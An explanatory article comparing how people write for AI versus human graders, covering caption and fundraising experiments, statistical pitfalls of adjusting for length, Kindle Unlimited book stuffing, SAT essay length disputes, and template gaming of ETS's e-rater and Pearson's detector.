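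Volunteers who were neither paid for quality nor evaluated by AI spent 294 seconds on their message. Pay for quality added about 42 seconds when people evaluated the messages, but AI evaluation reduced that gain by 23 seconds. A reduction this large could occur by chance 7% to 9% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best. Without pay for quality, AI evaluation made a difference of only 7 seconds.

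The effect was larger among volunteers who cared less about the cause. Before the task, Abel and colleagues had asked everyone how much priority the government should give to food shortages. AI evaluation cut writing time by 36 to 40 seconds among those below the median, with or without pay for quality, but had no detectable effect among the rest. Caption writers on Prolific presumably have no cause to believe in, so they may be more like the less committed volunteers. However, spending less time doesn't necessarily mean taking less care. Among the caption writers, the drop in time reflected more pasting, and the same could be true of some of the volunteers.

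The volunteers also doubted AI's ability to identify the most effective messages, rating it about a point below that of human evaluators on a scale from 0 to 10. A ranking scheme doesn't rule out this doubt, which in the multitask model is enough by itself to make a text longer and worse.

It is unclear how much of the lost effort comes from this doubt. Among the less committed volunteers, about a quarter of the reduction in writing time disappeared when Abel and colleagues controlled for how effective each person thought the evaluation was. They call perceived effectiveness the main mechanism because perceived fairness and transparency explained even less. But about three-quarters of the reduction remains unexplained, and people who didn't try hard for other reasons may also have been quicker to find fault with the evaluator.

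Abel and colleagues truthfully told one group that the AI had been instructed to apply human standards, judging how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable a message was. The share of volunteers who expected emotional language and anecdotes to do well was about 20 percentage points higher in this group than in the ordinary AI group. Yet this group spent no more time writing and had no more faith in the AI's judgment.

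This seems to conflict with Goergen and colleagues' finding that correcting a belief about the assessor changed behaviour. Both results could hold if different beliefs affect different choices. Putting one of your qualities first takes no more effort than putting another first, so you may as well guess what the assessor prefers. Working longer on a message only makes sense if you think the assessor will notice the improvement. Once you hear that an AI looks for emotional appeal, you know what to write, but that doesn't convince you the AI can tell a moving message from a clumsy one.

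People may also paste less for a human because they don't want to look as though they relied on AI. Almog and colleagues cite Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2024), who found that people evaluating applications to an NGO marked down cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT, although nobody had told them to. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a field experiment with 449 online workers, some workers were asked whether their feedback should include how much they had relied on AI, and about 30% wanted it left out. A small group did most of the pasting in the caption experiment, so even a few embarrassed writers could produce the difference.

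### Shorter answers in an interview

An older experiment found the opposite effect on length. Langer, König and Hemsing (2020), in *Is anybody listening?*, gave 124 people, most of them students in Germany, a mock job interview in which they recorded spoken answers. Those who expected a computer to evaluate the recordings gave shorter answers than those who expected a human. They also reported less deceptive impression management (misleading an interviewer to look good) and felt they had fewer opportunities to perform.

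Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. A bored caption writer can paste in a long text from elsewhere, whereas a speaker who loses interest just stops talking. The interviewees had no real job to win, while the caption writers could more than triple their pay. In 2020, people may also have pictured a much cruder program than ChatGPT. With 124 participants, the result isn't very precise, but it is reason enough not to assume that people always produce more for a machine. Whether they do probably depends on how easily they can add length and what they think the machine can understand.

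There is little sign so far that these reactions fade as people use AI more, as they should if unfamiliarity were the cause. In the study by Abel and colleagues, people who used AI several times a week thought more highly of its judgment than others did, but being judged by AI didn't affect the time they spent or the quality of their messages any more favorably. Goergen and colleagues likewise found no reliable link between the size of their effect and how much people knew about AI or how often they used it. The effect was stronger among younger people, though they might be expected to be more comfortable with the technology. These studies compared different people at one time, however, so writers' habits could still change after a machine has graded them many times.

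A week after the task, Abel and colleagues told the volunteers in the fundraising study whether their message had scored above or below the median, and invited them to write a campaign slogan without extra pay. Learning that they had scored above the median improved people's opinion of the evaluation, but those evaluated by AI still rated it as less fair and less effective than those evaluated by people did. Among unpaid volunteers who learned they had scored below the median, those evaluated by AI spent about 13 seconds less on the slogan than those evaluated by people, though this estimate is imprecise.

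Employers who use AI often keep a person involved, which seems to reduce people's reaction to AI assessment without eliminating it. Goergen and colleagues told some participants that AI would assess them in the early stages and a human would make the final decision. These participants' self-descriptions fell between those of people who expected only AI and people who expected only a human.

Outside the laboratory, the choice of grader can also affect who takes part. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (2026), a preregistered online experiment, found that people were less likely to apply for a job when a large language model helped evaluate applications, and that this deterred women more than men. Avery, Ip and colleagues followed more than 3,000 real job applicants in *The Unintended Effects of Recruitment Technology*. Being asked for a recorded interview deterred 44% to 53% of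 them from continuing, compared with 9% for a live video interview. Men were less likely to drop out when they expected a human to evaluate the recording.

The caption experiment largely avoided this problem because people learned who would grade them only after they had agreed to take part, and the two groups were almost equal in size. When an employer announces AI grading in a job advertisement, people know about it before they decide whether to apply. If applications then get longer, the same kinds of people may be writing more, or people who write briefly may have stopped applying.

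## How much of the quality gap length explains

Longer captions may be better or worse than shorter ones, so Almog and colleagues also compared the quality of the two groups' captions. ChatGPT and the three graduate students each graded every caption, regardless of which grader its writer had expected. All the graders followed the same instructions. A caption's marks on the three criteria added up to a score out of 9.

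ChatGPT and the student graders disagreed about which group wrote better captions. ChatGPT gave an average of 6.05 to the captions written for ChatGPT and 6.32 to those written for a human. The three students scored the captions written for ChatGPT slightly higher, at 5.07 compared with 4.97, a difference that came from two of the students.

Both differences could be due to chance. The reported p-values, 0.0001 for ChatGPT's scores and 0.0046 for the students', overstate the evidence in the same way as the one for length. If each writer counted as one observation, chance would produce a gap at least as large as ChatGPT's about 38% of the time and at least as large as the students' about 53% of the time. The real uncertainty is smaller than these percentages suggest, but neither raw gap is solid evidence on its own.

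### Subtracting the points for length

Almog and colleagues think length may explain the disagreement, because the students rewarded it more. In a regression of scores on the writer's group and the caption's length, 100 more characters went with about 1 more point from the students and 0.5 from ChatGPT. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer on average, so their extra length was worth about 0.22 points to the students and 0.11 to ChatGPT. Subtracting these points from the raw gaps gives the gaps at equal length:

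| | Students' scores | ChatGPT's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Captions written for ChatGPT | 5.07 | 6.05 |
| Captions written for a human | 4.97 | 6.32 |
| Raw gap | +0.10 | −0.27 |
| Points for 22 extra characters | +0.22 | +0.11 |
| Gap at equal length | about −0.12 | about −0.38 |

At equal length, both kinds of grader give higher scores to the captions written for a human. Almog and colleagues do not report the last two rows, which are calculated from rounded figures. They estimate that, at equal length, the captions written for ChatGPT score between 12.1% and 20.5% of a standard deviation lower. This range covers the students' scores and several sets of ChatGPT scores, each produced with different prompts or different settings for how much its answers vary.

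The two sets of numbers roughly agree. The reported p-values imply standard deviations of about 1.1 points for the students' average scores and 2.2 for ChatGPT's, so gaps of −0.12 and −0.38 are about 11% and 17% of a standard deviation. Almog and colleagues' estimates also adjust for the photograph and the writer's demographics, and allow for repeated captions by the same person. All are significant at the 5% level, so the statistical evidence for a deficit at equal length is stronger than for either raw gap.

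Measured against these standard deviations, the students weighted length even more heavily than the ratio of two to one suggests. Captions that were longer by one standard deviation, about 79 characters, scored about 0.8 points higher with the students, or 0.7 of a standard deviation of their scores, but only 0.4 points higher with ChatGPT, or 0.2 of a standard deviation. The spread of the scores matters as well as the number of points because the bonuses depended on rank. Part of the contrast arises because averaging three people's scores narrows their spread, so the contrast would probably be smaller with a single student's scores.

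Even so, the different length weights don't fully account for the disagreement. Comparing at equal length reduces the difference between the gaps from 0.37 points to 0.26. In standard deviations, the difference shrinks much more, from about 0.21 to 0.06.

### A deficit that length hides

When researchers say that length explains part of a gap, they usually mean that the gap shrinks once they hold length fixed. For example, in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, the treatment lowered quality scores on one task by 4.96 points, and the analysis attributed 1.61 of those points, about a third, to a change in word count.

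The same calculation gives absurd answers for the captions. Length would explain 220% of the gap in the students' scores (0.22 divided by 0.10) and −41% of the gap in ChatGPT's (0.11 divided by −0.27). This happens because length and the captions' other features affected the scores in opposite directions. The extra characters raised the ChatGPT group's scores, which hid a deficit that had some other cause, such as less interesting descriptions.

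Statisticians call this suppression. According to *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000), researchers measure it by adding a third variable and seeing how the relationship changes, the same way they measure how far such a variable transmits an effect or creates a misleading one. They can tell these cases apart only by knowing the situation.

Whether the hidden deficit matters to an employer depends on what the extra characters contain. If four more words name a second object in the photograph, the caption deserves its extra points, and subtracting them is unfair to the writer. But the points were a mistake if those words are padding, and the gap at equal length is then the better measure.

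The comparison in Abel and colleagues' fundraising experiment doesn't depend on this choice, because they reported message quality without adjusting for length. They recruited 1,000 people to rate the messages from 0 to 100. Among volunteers who weren't paid for quality, those who expected AI evaluation wrote messages that scored about 2 points lower (0.075 of a standard deviation), which is only weak evidence of a difference. Among those paid for quality, who were more like the caption writers, the difference was less than a point and could easily be chance. If AI evaluation makes writing worse overall, the effect in this experiment was small.

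### Pasting as a rival explanation

Pasted text is another possible explanation for why the students slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT. The students gave higher scores to captions with pasted text, and the ChatGPT group pasted about twice as often. When Almog and colleagues compared the two groups' typed and pasted captions separately, the students' scores no longer differed significantly between the groups. ChatGPT still gave higher scores to the captions written for a human in both comparisons.

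The share of captions that were pasted differed by 9.7 percentage points. For pasting to explain the whole 0.10-point gap in the students' scores, pasted captions would have to score about 1 point higher than typed ones (0.097 × 1 ≈ 0.10), which is as much as the students gave for 100 extra characters. A difference that large is possible because a pasted caption may be both longer and better written, especially if it came from ChatGPT.

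Pasting and length are hard to separate for the same reason. If a pasted caption gets a high score, the students may have liked its length, its polish or both. If a regression includes length but not pasting, the length weight will be too high because it picks up some of the effect of polish. A comparison of pasted and typed captions overstates the effect of pasting because it includes the effect of the extra length.

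Both explanations could be true, though. The ChatGPT group's captions were longer even among typed captions, and the students rewarded length. If typed captions from the two groups still earned the same scores, those written for ChatGPT must have been worse in some other way. But "no significant difference" doesn't mean the scores were the same.

Almog and colleagues expect that adjusting for pasting as well as length would increase the deficit. If the students gave pasted captions half a point more than typed captions of the same length, the ChatGPT group's extra pasting would have raised its average by about 0.05 points. Removing this advantage would lower the group's adjusted score further. Giving pasting its own weight would also slightly reduce the length weight, which would offset some of the change.

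### Equal lengths, different writers

A more serious problem is that the experiment changed how long the captions were. Random assignment made the two groups of writers similar at the start, but the people who wrote 250 characters for ChatGPT may still differ from those who wrote 250 for a human.

Suppose there are only two kinds of writer, careful and hasty, in equal numbers in both groups. The grader ignores length, so careful writers always score 6 and hasty ones always score 4. Careful writers also tend to write more, and everyone writes 50 characters more for ChatGPT.

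| Writer | Expected grader | Characters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Human | 250 | 6 |
| Hasty | Human | 200 | 4 |
| Careful | ChatGPT | 300 | 6 |
| Hasty | ChatGPT | 250 | 4 |

Both groups average 5, so expecting ChatGPT did not lower quality. But the only two captions of equal length have 250 characters each, and the one written for ChatGPT scores 2 points lower because its writer was hasty and the other's was careful. A regression that controls for length produces the same false 2-point deficit, along with a length weight of 4 points per 100 characters when the true weight is zero.

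If hasty writers wrote the longer captions, comparing captions of equal length would instead make the ChatGPT group look better than it was. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) show in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that this kind of bias can be any size and go in either direction. They found that 35 of 75 experiments in three leading political science journals had controlled for, or selected cases by, something the treatment could have changed.

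They also ran an experiment to produce the bias deliberately. About 1,200 people read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court, and half of them also learned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. This endorsement lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. Yet among people who saw her political views as close to their own, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. The endorsement had made Eid look more conservative, so the people who still felt close to her after learning of it were more conservative to begin with than those who felt close to her in the other group.

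Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, distinguish two problems with holding a variable such as length fixed. The simpler one is that if a treatment works partly through length, holding length fixed removes that part of its effect. This is a problem for someone who wants the treatment's total effect, but not for someone who wants to know what else the treatment did. The other problem arises when something unmeasured, such as carefulness, affects both length and scores. Treated and untreated writers who write the same amount will then tend to differ in carefulness, which distorts the estimates of both effects.

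The deficit of 12.1% to 20.5% therefore depends only partly on random assignment. Random assignment supports the difference in length and the raw gaps in scores, but the gap at equal length also requires the assumption that nothing unmeasured makes some people write both longer and better captions. That assumption is hard to believe. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* gives a similar warning about its own split between word count and everything else.

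### How wrong the length weight would have to be

The damage is easier to judge if we replace the estimated length weight with an unknown true one. Let w be the number of points that 100 extra characters really add when the same writer provides the same content. If w is the same for everyone, then

gap in the students' scores at equal length = 0.10 − 0.22w

With the estimated weight of 1, this gives −0.12. It reaches zero when w is about 0.45. So if more than about half of the students' apparent reward for length really reflected better writing by people who write more, their scores show no deficit.

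The conclusion from ChatGPT's scores depends much less on the adjustment. The gap in those scores is −0.27 − 0.22w, which is negative even if length is given no weight. If we trust ChatGPT's judgment of quality, we can conclude without adjusting for length that people wrote worse captions for it, although the raw gap of −0.27 may be partly chance. We need the adjustment to claim that human graders agree.

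Correlations have overstated the effect of length on scores elsewhere. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Long answers differ from short ones in more than length, so the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to change only their length. Rewriting also tends to fix typos, so they had GPT-4o reverse the change in length with a second rewrite, then compared the two rewrites. Length affected scores much less than the simple comparisons suggested, and the researchers concluded that the apparent bias towards length may be mostly an artefact.

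Length can predict a disagreement between graders without causing it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), length was among the features that best predicted how far two Gemma language models would differ in scoring a text. An editing program then shortened 24 texts to about 69% of their length while keeping their technical claims and numbers. The gap between the two models' scores barely changed on average, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than about 0.2 standard deviations. The caption graders may not behave like these models, but the result is a reason to doubt that they disagreed because they weighted length differently.

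### Experiments that would separate the two

The most direct solution would be to repeat the caption experiment and require everyone to write between 240 and 250 characters, whichever grader they expect. Because writers could no longer choose the length, both groups would contain the same mix of careful and hasty writers, and any difference in scores would have to come from something other than length.

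A better version would assign caption lengths at random. Each person writes 20 captions, so the website could ask for about 200 characters for some photographs, 250 for others and 300 for the rest. This would show how the same people score at different lengths, and whether the gap between the groups changes with length. However, writers might pad their captions to reach the assigned length, so the extra words could earn more or fewer points than words they chose to write.

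Researchers can also vary the length of existing texts. Gligorić, Anderson and West (2019), in *Causal Effects of Brevity on Style and Success in Social Media*, took 60 tweets of exactly 250 characters and paid people to shorten each one to eight target lengths without losing essential information. Other people answered three questions about each shortened tweet to check that it kept the original meaning. The shortest versions were exempt from this check because keeping the meaning at that length was practically impossible. A separate group then saw each edited tweet beside the original and guessed which would get more retweets.

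Editing alone improved the tweets, often because it fixed typos. The researchers therefore included versions that were at most five characters shorter, and these beat the original for 65% of the tweets. Tweets that were 10% to 20% shorter did better still. By contrast, an earlier study that compared tweets by the same user with the same link had found that the longer one tended to do better.

People who guess at retweets look for different things than graders who reward effort and accuracy, so length may well add more to a caption's score. The same method would still work, without new writers. An editor could cut 22 characters from each caption in a sample of the existing ones without removing any detail, and make small corrections to a second copy without shortening it. New graders could then score both versions. If the cut lowered scores by less than about 0.10 points, the human-graded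 deficit would disappear.

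## What writers did under real systems that rewarded length

In the caption experiment, people wrote for little more than an hour and had no chance to find out what their grader liked. Authors who live off their books and students who retake a language test have months or years to find out, and they share what they learn. Nobody assigns them to graders at random, so their behaviour is harder to interpret. It is easier to interpret when a company changes its pay rule for everyone on the same day, as Amazon did with its ebook subscription in July 2015.

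### Paying by the book

Amazon launched Kindle Unlimited, an ebook subscription, in July 2014. For $9.99 a month, readers could borrow as many of its ebooks as they liked, many of them self-published. Amazon set aside a sum each month and divided it among the self-published authors. Ingram (2015) explains in *Amazon’s new way of paying authors makes sense, and here’s why* that an author at first earned a fee for every borrower who got past 10% of the book. The fee was the same for a pamphlet and a 500-page novel. *Amazon Changes Kindle Unlimited Payout Method* (2015), a post on an author's blog, reports that the fee had dropped to $1.33 by October 2014.

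Authors therefore gained by writing short books. These take less time to write, and a reader reaches 10% of a 40-page novella after four pages, compared with 50 pages for a 500-page novel. Authors also gained by splitting up long books. If a reader got just past page 30 of a 300-page novel, the author earned $1.33. If the author split the novel into six 50-page instalments, a reader who borrowed all six and got just past page 5 of each would have read about as much, but the author would earn $7.98.

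Ingram quotes the author Chuck Wendig, who complained that the rule punished writers of normal-length novels and encouraged others to split theirs into instalments.

### Paying by the page

From 1 July 2015, Amazon paid for each page that a customer read for the first time. It said it was responding to authors who wanted their pay to reflect the length of their books and how much of them people read. Its announcement, which BroadwayWorld reprinted, gave the example of a $10 million fund and 100 million pages, or 10 cents a page. The real rate was much lower. Packer, a self-published author, reported that subscribers had read 1.9 billion pages in June and that Amazon had promised a fund of at least $11 million for July, which works out at about 0.58 cents a page.

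The table compares what an author earned under each rule from one reader who finished the book.

| Length of book | Flat fee, October 2014 | Pay per page, at 0.58 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 40 pages | $1.33 | $0.23 |
| 230 pages | $1.33 | $1.33 |
| 500 pages | $1.33 | $2.90 |
| 3,000 pages | $1.33 | $17.40 |

Estes (2015), in *An Experiment*, also put the payment for a 40-page novella at about 23 cents, and welcomed the change because longer books take more effort to write, edit and publish. Writers no longer earned more by splitting a novel, since 300 pages earned about $1.74 whether they were published as one book or in six parts. They could still earn more by adding pages, as long as people read them.

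Advice to authors changed within days. The Write Life's *Into Kindle Publishing?* (9 July 2015) recommended writing longer books. The Fussy Librarian's *Big changes on Kindle Unlimited royalties* suggested that novella writers bundle several into a collection of more than 200 pages. Packer described a smaller choice, of a kind many honest writers must face, between adding illustrations to explain a step and writing another 90 words. If Kindle Unlimited's pay were the only consideration, Packer would now lean towards the words.

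Amazon paid only for pages that people read, which made padding riskier than it is with a grader who only counts words. Suppose readers get through an average of 240 pages of a 300-page novel. If the author pads it to 400 pages and bored readers stop after 200, the author loses a sixth of the income. Ingram reports the view that the new rule would discourage padding for this reason. Some authors still earned well from long books without padding them. Overland's *Welcome to the jungle* (2015) reports that J.A. Konrath earned $2,892 from one novel in July 2015, which he thought was because people tended to finish it.

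### Pages that nobody read

This safeguard worked only if Amazon could tell reading from skipping. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, Amazon didn't track how long readers spent on each page, so someone who jumped to the end of a book could earn its author credit for the skipped pages. Some publishers put the table of contents at the back. Others packed dozens of translations into one file, so readers had to skip hundreds of pages to find the language they wanted. Some books, sometimes thousands of pages long, also had links that promised prizes and took readers straight to the end.

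Axios' *What we're reading* summarises Sarah Jeong's investigation of this "book stuffing" for The Verge. Authors also used large type, wide spacing and filler they bought ready-made or paid ghostwriters to write. A 3,000-page book could bring in about $14, roughly ten times the old flat fee.

Much of that money came out of other authors' pay, because they all shared one monthly fund. Based on figures from summer 2015, an extra 100 million pages of filler would have cut everyone's rate by 5%. The stuffed books weren't necessarily worse, at least in their opening pages. Pasting old stories behind a new one takes hardly any time away from writing the new one, so k would be close to zero in the multitask model.

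Amazon had anticipated some of this. From the start it counted pages at a standard font size and line spacing, usually beginning at chapter 1, so large type shouldn't have earned anything extra. The first count must have been imperfect, because Amazon recounted every book in February 2016 after improving how it standardised fonts and spacing. It expected the average count to change by less than 5%, but Packer, in *The long and the short of the new Kindle Unlimited KENPC recount*, reports that some fiction authors lost 10% or more.

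Amazon also limited authors' earnings by crediting them for at most 3,000 pages per title and customer, under a rule quoted by Good e-Reader. The limit still applied in September 2026, according to Vappingo's *Kindle Unlimited Page Reads*. It removes any reason to go beyond 3,000 pages, but a 300-page novel can still grow tenfold before reaching the limit.

Amazon also set rules for what books could contain. After a trademark dispute among romance authors drew attention to stuffing, Axios reports, Amazon required books to represent their contents accurately and said it would remove deceptively stuffed ones. A separate help page, *Bonus Content*, covers extras such as other stories and previews of other books. Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+* bars authors from offering gifts, contest entries or extra material in exchange for reading. Amazon renamed the subscription Kindle+ on 21 October 2026,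 and Releasebot's *Kindle Direct Publishing Updates & Release Notes* (2026) confirms that it still pays by the page.

### What happened to the books

No published study appears to have compared the length of Kindle Unlimited books before and after July 2015, so the evidence that authors responded comes from their own accounts, journalists' reports and Amazon's countermeasures. Zoe York, a romance author, told The Verge that other large ebook shops didn't have the stuffing problem. If she is right, the pay rule is a more likely cause than a general fondness for long books among romance authors.

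It is fairly clear that some authors shortened or split their books when Amazon paid by the book, and that some inflated them when it paid by the page. We don't know how many did either, and we can't tell from the outside who meant to cheat. When Amazon removed suspicious books, it also blocked one by the novelist Walter Jon Williams that had its table of contents near the end. He had put it there so that people who previewed the book would see more of the story, and Amazon eventually restored the book.

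Even good data on book length could mislead. If an author rejoins six instalments of 50 pages into one book, the average length of the author's books rises from 50 pages to 300, though the author has written nothing new. Novella writers could also withdraw from the programme once their pay fell, as Amazon reminded them in its announcement. If they did, the average length of the remaining books would rise even if nobody had changed how they wrote. A convincing study would have to follow the same authors from 2014 to 2016, count all the words they published, and compare them with similar authors who had never enrolled.

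Authors can also earn more by publishing more books instead of longer ones. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, analysed the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and other works of genre fiction that appeared on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They looked for AI-written text and tracked sales, but did not track length. Of 385 authors who kept releasing books with substantial AI text after their first such book, 287 published more books per month than they had before it. This increase can't be attributed to page-based pay, since making books easier to write would raise output under almost any pay rule. But it means that a study of average book length could miss much of what authors do to get paid for more pages. In September 2026, Amazon limited authors to two new titles a week in each format.

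The effect of page-based pay on quality is even harder to determine, because we would have to know what the same authors would have written under another rule. Some of the longer books may well have been better, since authors who no longer had to split up a novel could pace it properly.

### The dispute over the SAT essay

In March 2005, the SAT added an essay that students had 25 minutes to write. Two people each spent two or three minutes grading it from 1 to 6, and their marks added up to a score from 2 to 12. The scoring instructions did not award points for length.

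Les Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suspected that these graders rewarded length. *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors* (Winerip, 2005) describes how Perelman counted the words in every graded sample that the College Board had made public: 15 in a book for schools, 23 on its website and 16 used to train graders. The shortest, at about 100 words, got a 1, and the longest, at about 400, got a 6. Perelman said that anyone who graded the essays by length without reading them would be right over 90% of the time. In *New SAT*, his own article in the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that he could guess a score from across a room.

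Kobrin and colleagues tested this claim on their sample of real essays and concluded that the relationship was much weaker than critics had said. The correlation was 0.62 overall and ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 across the six essay questions. Five-paragraph essays, which teachers often blamed the test for encouraging, had the highest average score, but the number of paragraphs made almost no difference once the researchers adjusted for word count.

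Perelman and the College Board agreed more than they seemed to. In Perelman's samples, 300 words separated the lowest score from the highest, or 30 words for each point on the scale from 2 to 12. In the College Board's data, essays that scored a point higher were also about 30 words longer on average (0.62 × 81.5 ÷ 1.7). The two sets of essays differed in how closely they followed this trend.

Length and score were bound to correlate more strongly in Perelman's samples, because a testing company publishes examples of every grade, while most real essays get a middling one. In a sample with equal numbers of essays at each grade from 1 to 6, the standard deviation of the scores would be about 3.4 on the scale from 2 to 12, twice the 1.7 that Kobrin and colleagues found. If essays with the same score varied in length as much as they did in the real data, the correlation would rise from 0.62 to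 about 0.85. The samples also left out good short essays, which College Board officials admitted was a mistake.

A 90% success rate is far too high for real essays. Scores predicted from word count alone were typically off by about 1.4 points. If these errors follow a bell curve, the prediction would be within one point of the real score about 54% of the time, compared with about 44% for guessing the average score for every essay.

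None of this shows whether students earned points for padding, but the correlations that Kobrin and colleagues published allow a rough check. Multiple-choice questions on grammar and style made up three-quarters of the overall writing score. If two students have the same essay score but one reached it partly by padding, the padder should tend to do worse on the multiple-choice questions. The published figures imply a tiny tendency in that direction, with a correlation of about −0.06 between essay length and the overall writing score among students with equal essay scores. The check is weak because multiple-choice questions don't test whether someone can build an argument, and because diligent students may both write more and know more grammar, which would hide an effect of padding. Settling the matter would take an experiment that lengthens the same essay without improving it.

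It is also unclear how far students acted on what they heard. Perelman told Winerip that he would advise students to write as much as possible and include lots of facts, even invented ones, although he taught his own students the opposite. His advice appeared in The New York Times in May 2005. The essays that Kobrin and colleagues studied came from March, May and June of that year, so their sample mostly predates any coaching that the controversy inspired. About 84% of the essays reached the second page, but nobody knows how many would have if students hadn't believed that reaching it impressed graders.

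UPI (2010) reported that Milo Beckman, then 14, took the SAT twice and got a higher score for his second essay, which was longer but, he thought, worse. He collected line counts and scores from other students, 115 in all, and calculated that a correlation as strong as theirs had a 10⁻¹⁸ probability of arising by chance. With 115 essays, that would mean a correlation of about 0.7, slightly above the College Board's range. Such a small probability rules out luck, but it doesn't show whether the longer essays deserved their scores. The College Board dropped the essay after June 2021, except in some schools, so researchers can no longer see how most SAT candidates would respond to a different grading rule.

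### Shell language

Some people who take the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test for graduate schools, memorise stock phrasing, known as shell language. Researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the test, contrast this language with the "meat" of an argument.

*Identifying High-Level Organizational Elements in Argumentative Discourse* (Madnani, Heilman and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from an essay about whether grizzly bears once lived in Labrador. The writer begins with "The argument states that", which is shell, or organizational language. The writer then adds a whole sentence that would fit equally well in an essay about traffic or school uniforms, saying that the argument seems reasonable at first but has logical mistakes.

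Shell can also be detected because it recurs across questions. Madnani and colleagues took 170 essays on 57 different questions and looked for sequences of up to nine words that appeared in essays on at least half of the questions. Words about bears appear under only one question, so most of what recurs is shell. They used these sequences and other examples to write 25 patterns. One matches "I totally agree with the author" and variations such as "I will strongly disagree with the speaker".

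A list of patterns misses any phrase nobody thought of, so they added a statistical model that estimates the probability that each word is shell. Its inputs are how common the word is in essays and in ordinary English ("conclude" is much more common in essays), how many different essay questions it appears under, and whether the patterns matched the word or the one before it.

On 50 new essays, the combined program found 67% of the words that an expert had marked as shell, and 56% of the words it flagged were ones the expert had marked. Even experts don't fully agree on where shell starts and stops. A second expert marked 80% of the words the first had marked, and 69% of the second expert's marked words matched the first's.

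Bejar and colleagues ran a shell detector on more than 200,000 GRE essays and confirmed that its results agreed with the judgment of two scoring experts. They then used it to choose essays for rescoring, to find out whether shell had affected the original scores. They found no evidence that it had, although the new scores were lower, which suggests that the original graders had been lenient.

That is reassuring about GRE graders, but test takers may still have been padding their essays to raise their scores. A high shell count doesn't prove that they were, because every argument needs some words to introduce its claims, and some people pad from habit. The detector measures only the amount of shell in an essay, so it can't distinguish useful signposts from deliberate padding.

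### People and e-rater

The evidence is less reassuring for e-rater, a program ETS also uses to score essays. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) found that people and e-rater gave almost identical average scores to most groups of GRE test takers. A notable exception was essays from mainland China, which e-rater scored much higher. The gap on one of the two GRE essay tasks was 0.60 of a standard deviation, according to TOEFL Resources, an English teacher's blog that takes the figure from an article by Perelman.

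ETS researchers have suggested that coaching schools are responsible, because many of these schools in mainland China have students memorise large chunks of text. E-rater rewards this text for being grammatical and well organised, but human graders may notice that it has little to do with the question. The Chinese language itself is an unlikely cause, because Bridgeman and colleagues found no such gap for Taiwan.

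Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, used statistics and a review by human graders to look for the causes of these differences. The graders found that shell was common in essays from China. A passage from the study, quoted by TOEFL Resources, describes the resulting essays as three paragraphs long but short of ideas. ETS trains its graders to treat shell neutrally and look for original content beyond it. Nobody had trained e-rater to do this, so Ramineni and Williamson thought it might be scoring such essays too high.

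They also noticed that people seemed to apply rules with conditions, while e-rater added up weighted features. A person can decide that an essay without ideas deserves no more than a 3, however polished it is, but in a weighted sum every fluent memorised sentence can keep adding to the score. Ramineni and Williamson offered shell only as a hypothesis, and neither they nor Bridgeman and colleagues tested it by removing the memorised text and scoring the essays again.

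Whether fooling e-rater helped test-takers depended on how the test used e-rater's score. On the GRE, ETS used it only as a check. If it disagreed with the first human grader's score, a second person read the essay, and the final score came from people alone. On the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, ETS averaged the human and e-rater scores unless they were at least 1.5 points apart on a scale from 0 to 5. Memorised text that raised the e-rater score by a point without changing the human score would have raised the average by half a point.

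### Templates that change with the detector

There is direct evidence that some language-test candidates lengthen their answers on purpose. In interviews for *Test-takers have a say* (2023), people who had taken tests with automated scoring said they tried to write as much as the word limit allowed to score higher. Some had learned their tactics at language schools, others from fellow candidates or websites. The interviews were too few to show how common this is.

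The blog TOEFL Resources reports that ETS licensed e-rater to a Chinese test-preparation website, where students could adjust their essays until the program gave them a high score. It also describes how a coach might teach a fill-in-the-blank sentence, such as one claiming that something "can improve our overall physical condition", followed by a memorised sentence on the value of health. If a student does this in both main paragraphs, 15% to 20% of the essay is perfect English that the student didn't have to compose.

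Some templates supply nearly the whole essay. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, reproduce one from the internet with about 225 words and four blanks. They developed a program for the Pearson Test of English that compares each essay with a list of known templates and with the question, and measures how much of the text matches neither. In a trial on 106 essays, it caught 32 of the 55 that experts had classed as heavily templated and flagged none of the other 51.

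Graders struggle to spot templated text, however well they judge writing, because they recognise a template only after seeing nearly the same words in several essays. A grader who meets one for the first time tends to give the candidate the benefit of the doubt. When two graders independently judged whether 4,000 essays contained templated text, they agreed on 77%.

After Pearson introduced the detector, the share of essays it flagged fell steadily. Samant and colleagues doubted that candidates had given up on templates, and when they inspected recent essays and social media, they found that candidates had moved to new ones. People online were telling each other that "the algorithm had changed". Each time Pearson updated the program, detections jumped and then declined again as word spread. Samant and colleagues withheld the percentages and dates, so we can't say how quickly candidates adapted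 or how many did.

The detector may have done more than change which templates candidates use. Online videos increasingly warn that a template isn't enough for a high score, and that candidates also have to write about the actual question, fill the gaps with more than single words and avoid mistakes in what they add, which are skills that make a template much less necessary.

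## Human and machine marks compared on the same texts

In the caption experiment, extra length earned about twice as many points from the human graders as from ChatGPT. Results from essay studies are mixed. Human graders' scores rise faster with length than a model's in some studies and more slowly in others, and both patterns have appeared with Llama-3.1-70B.

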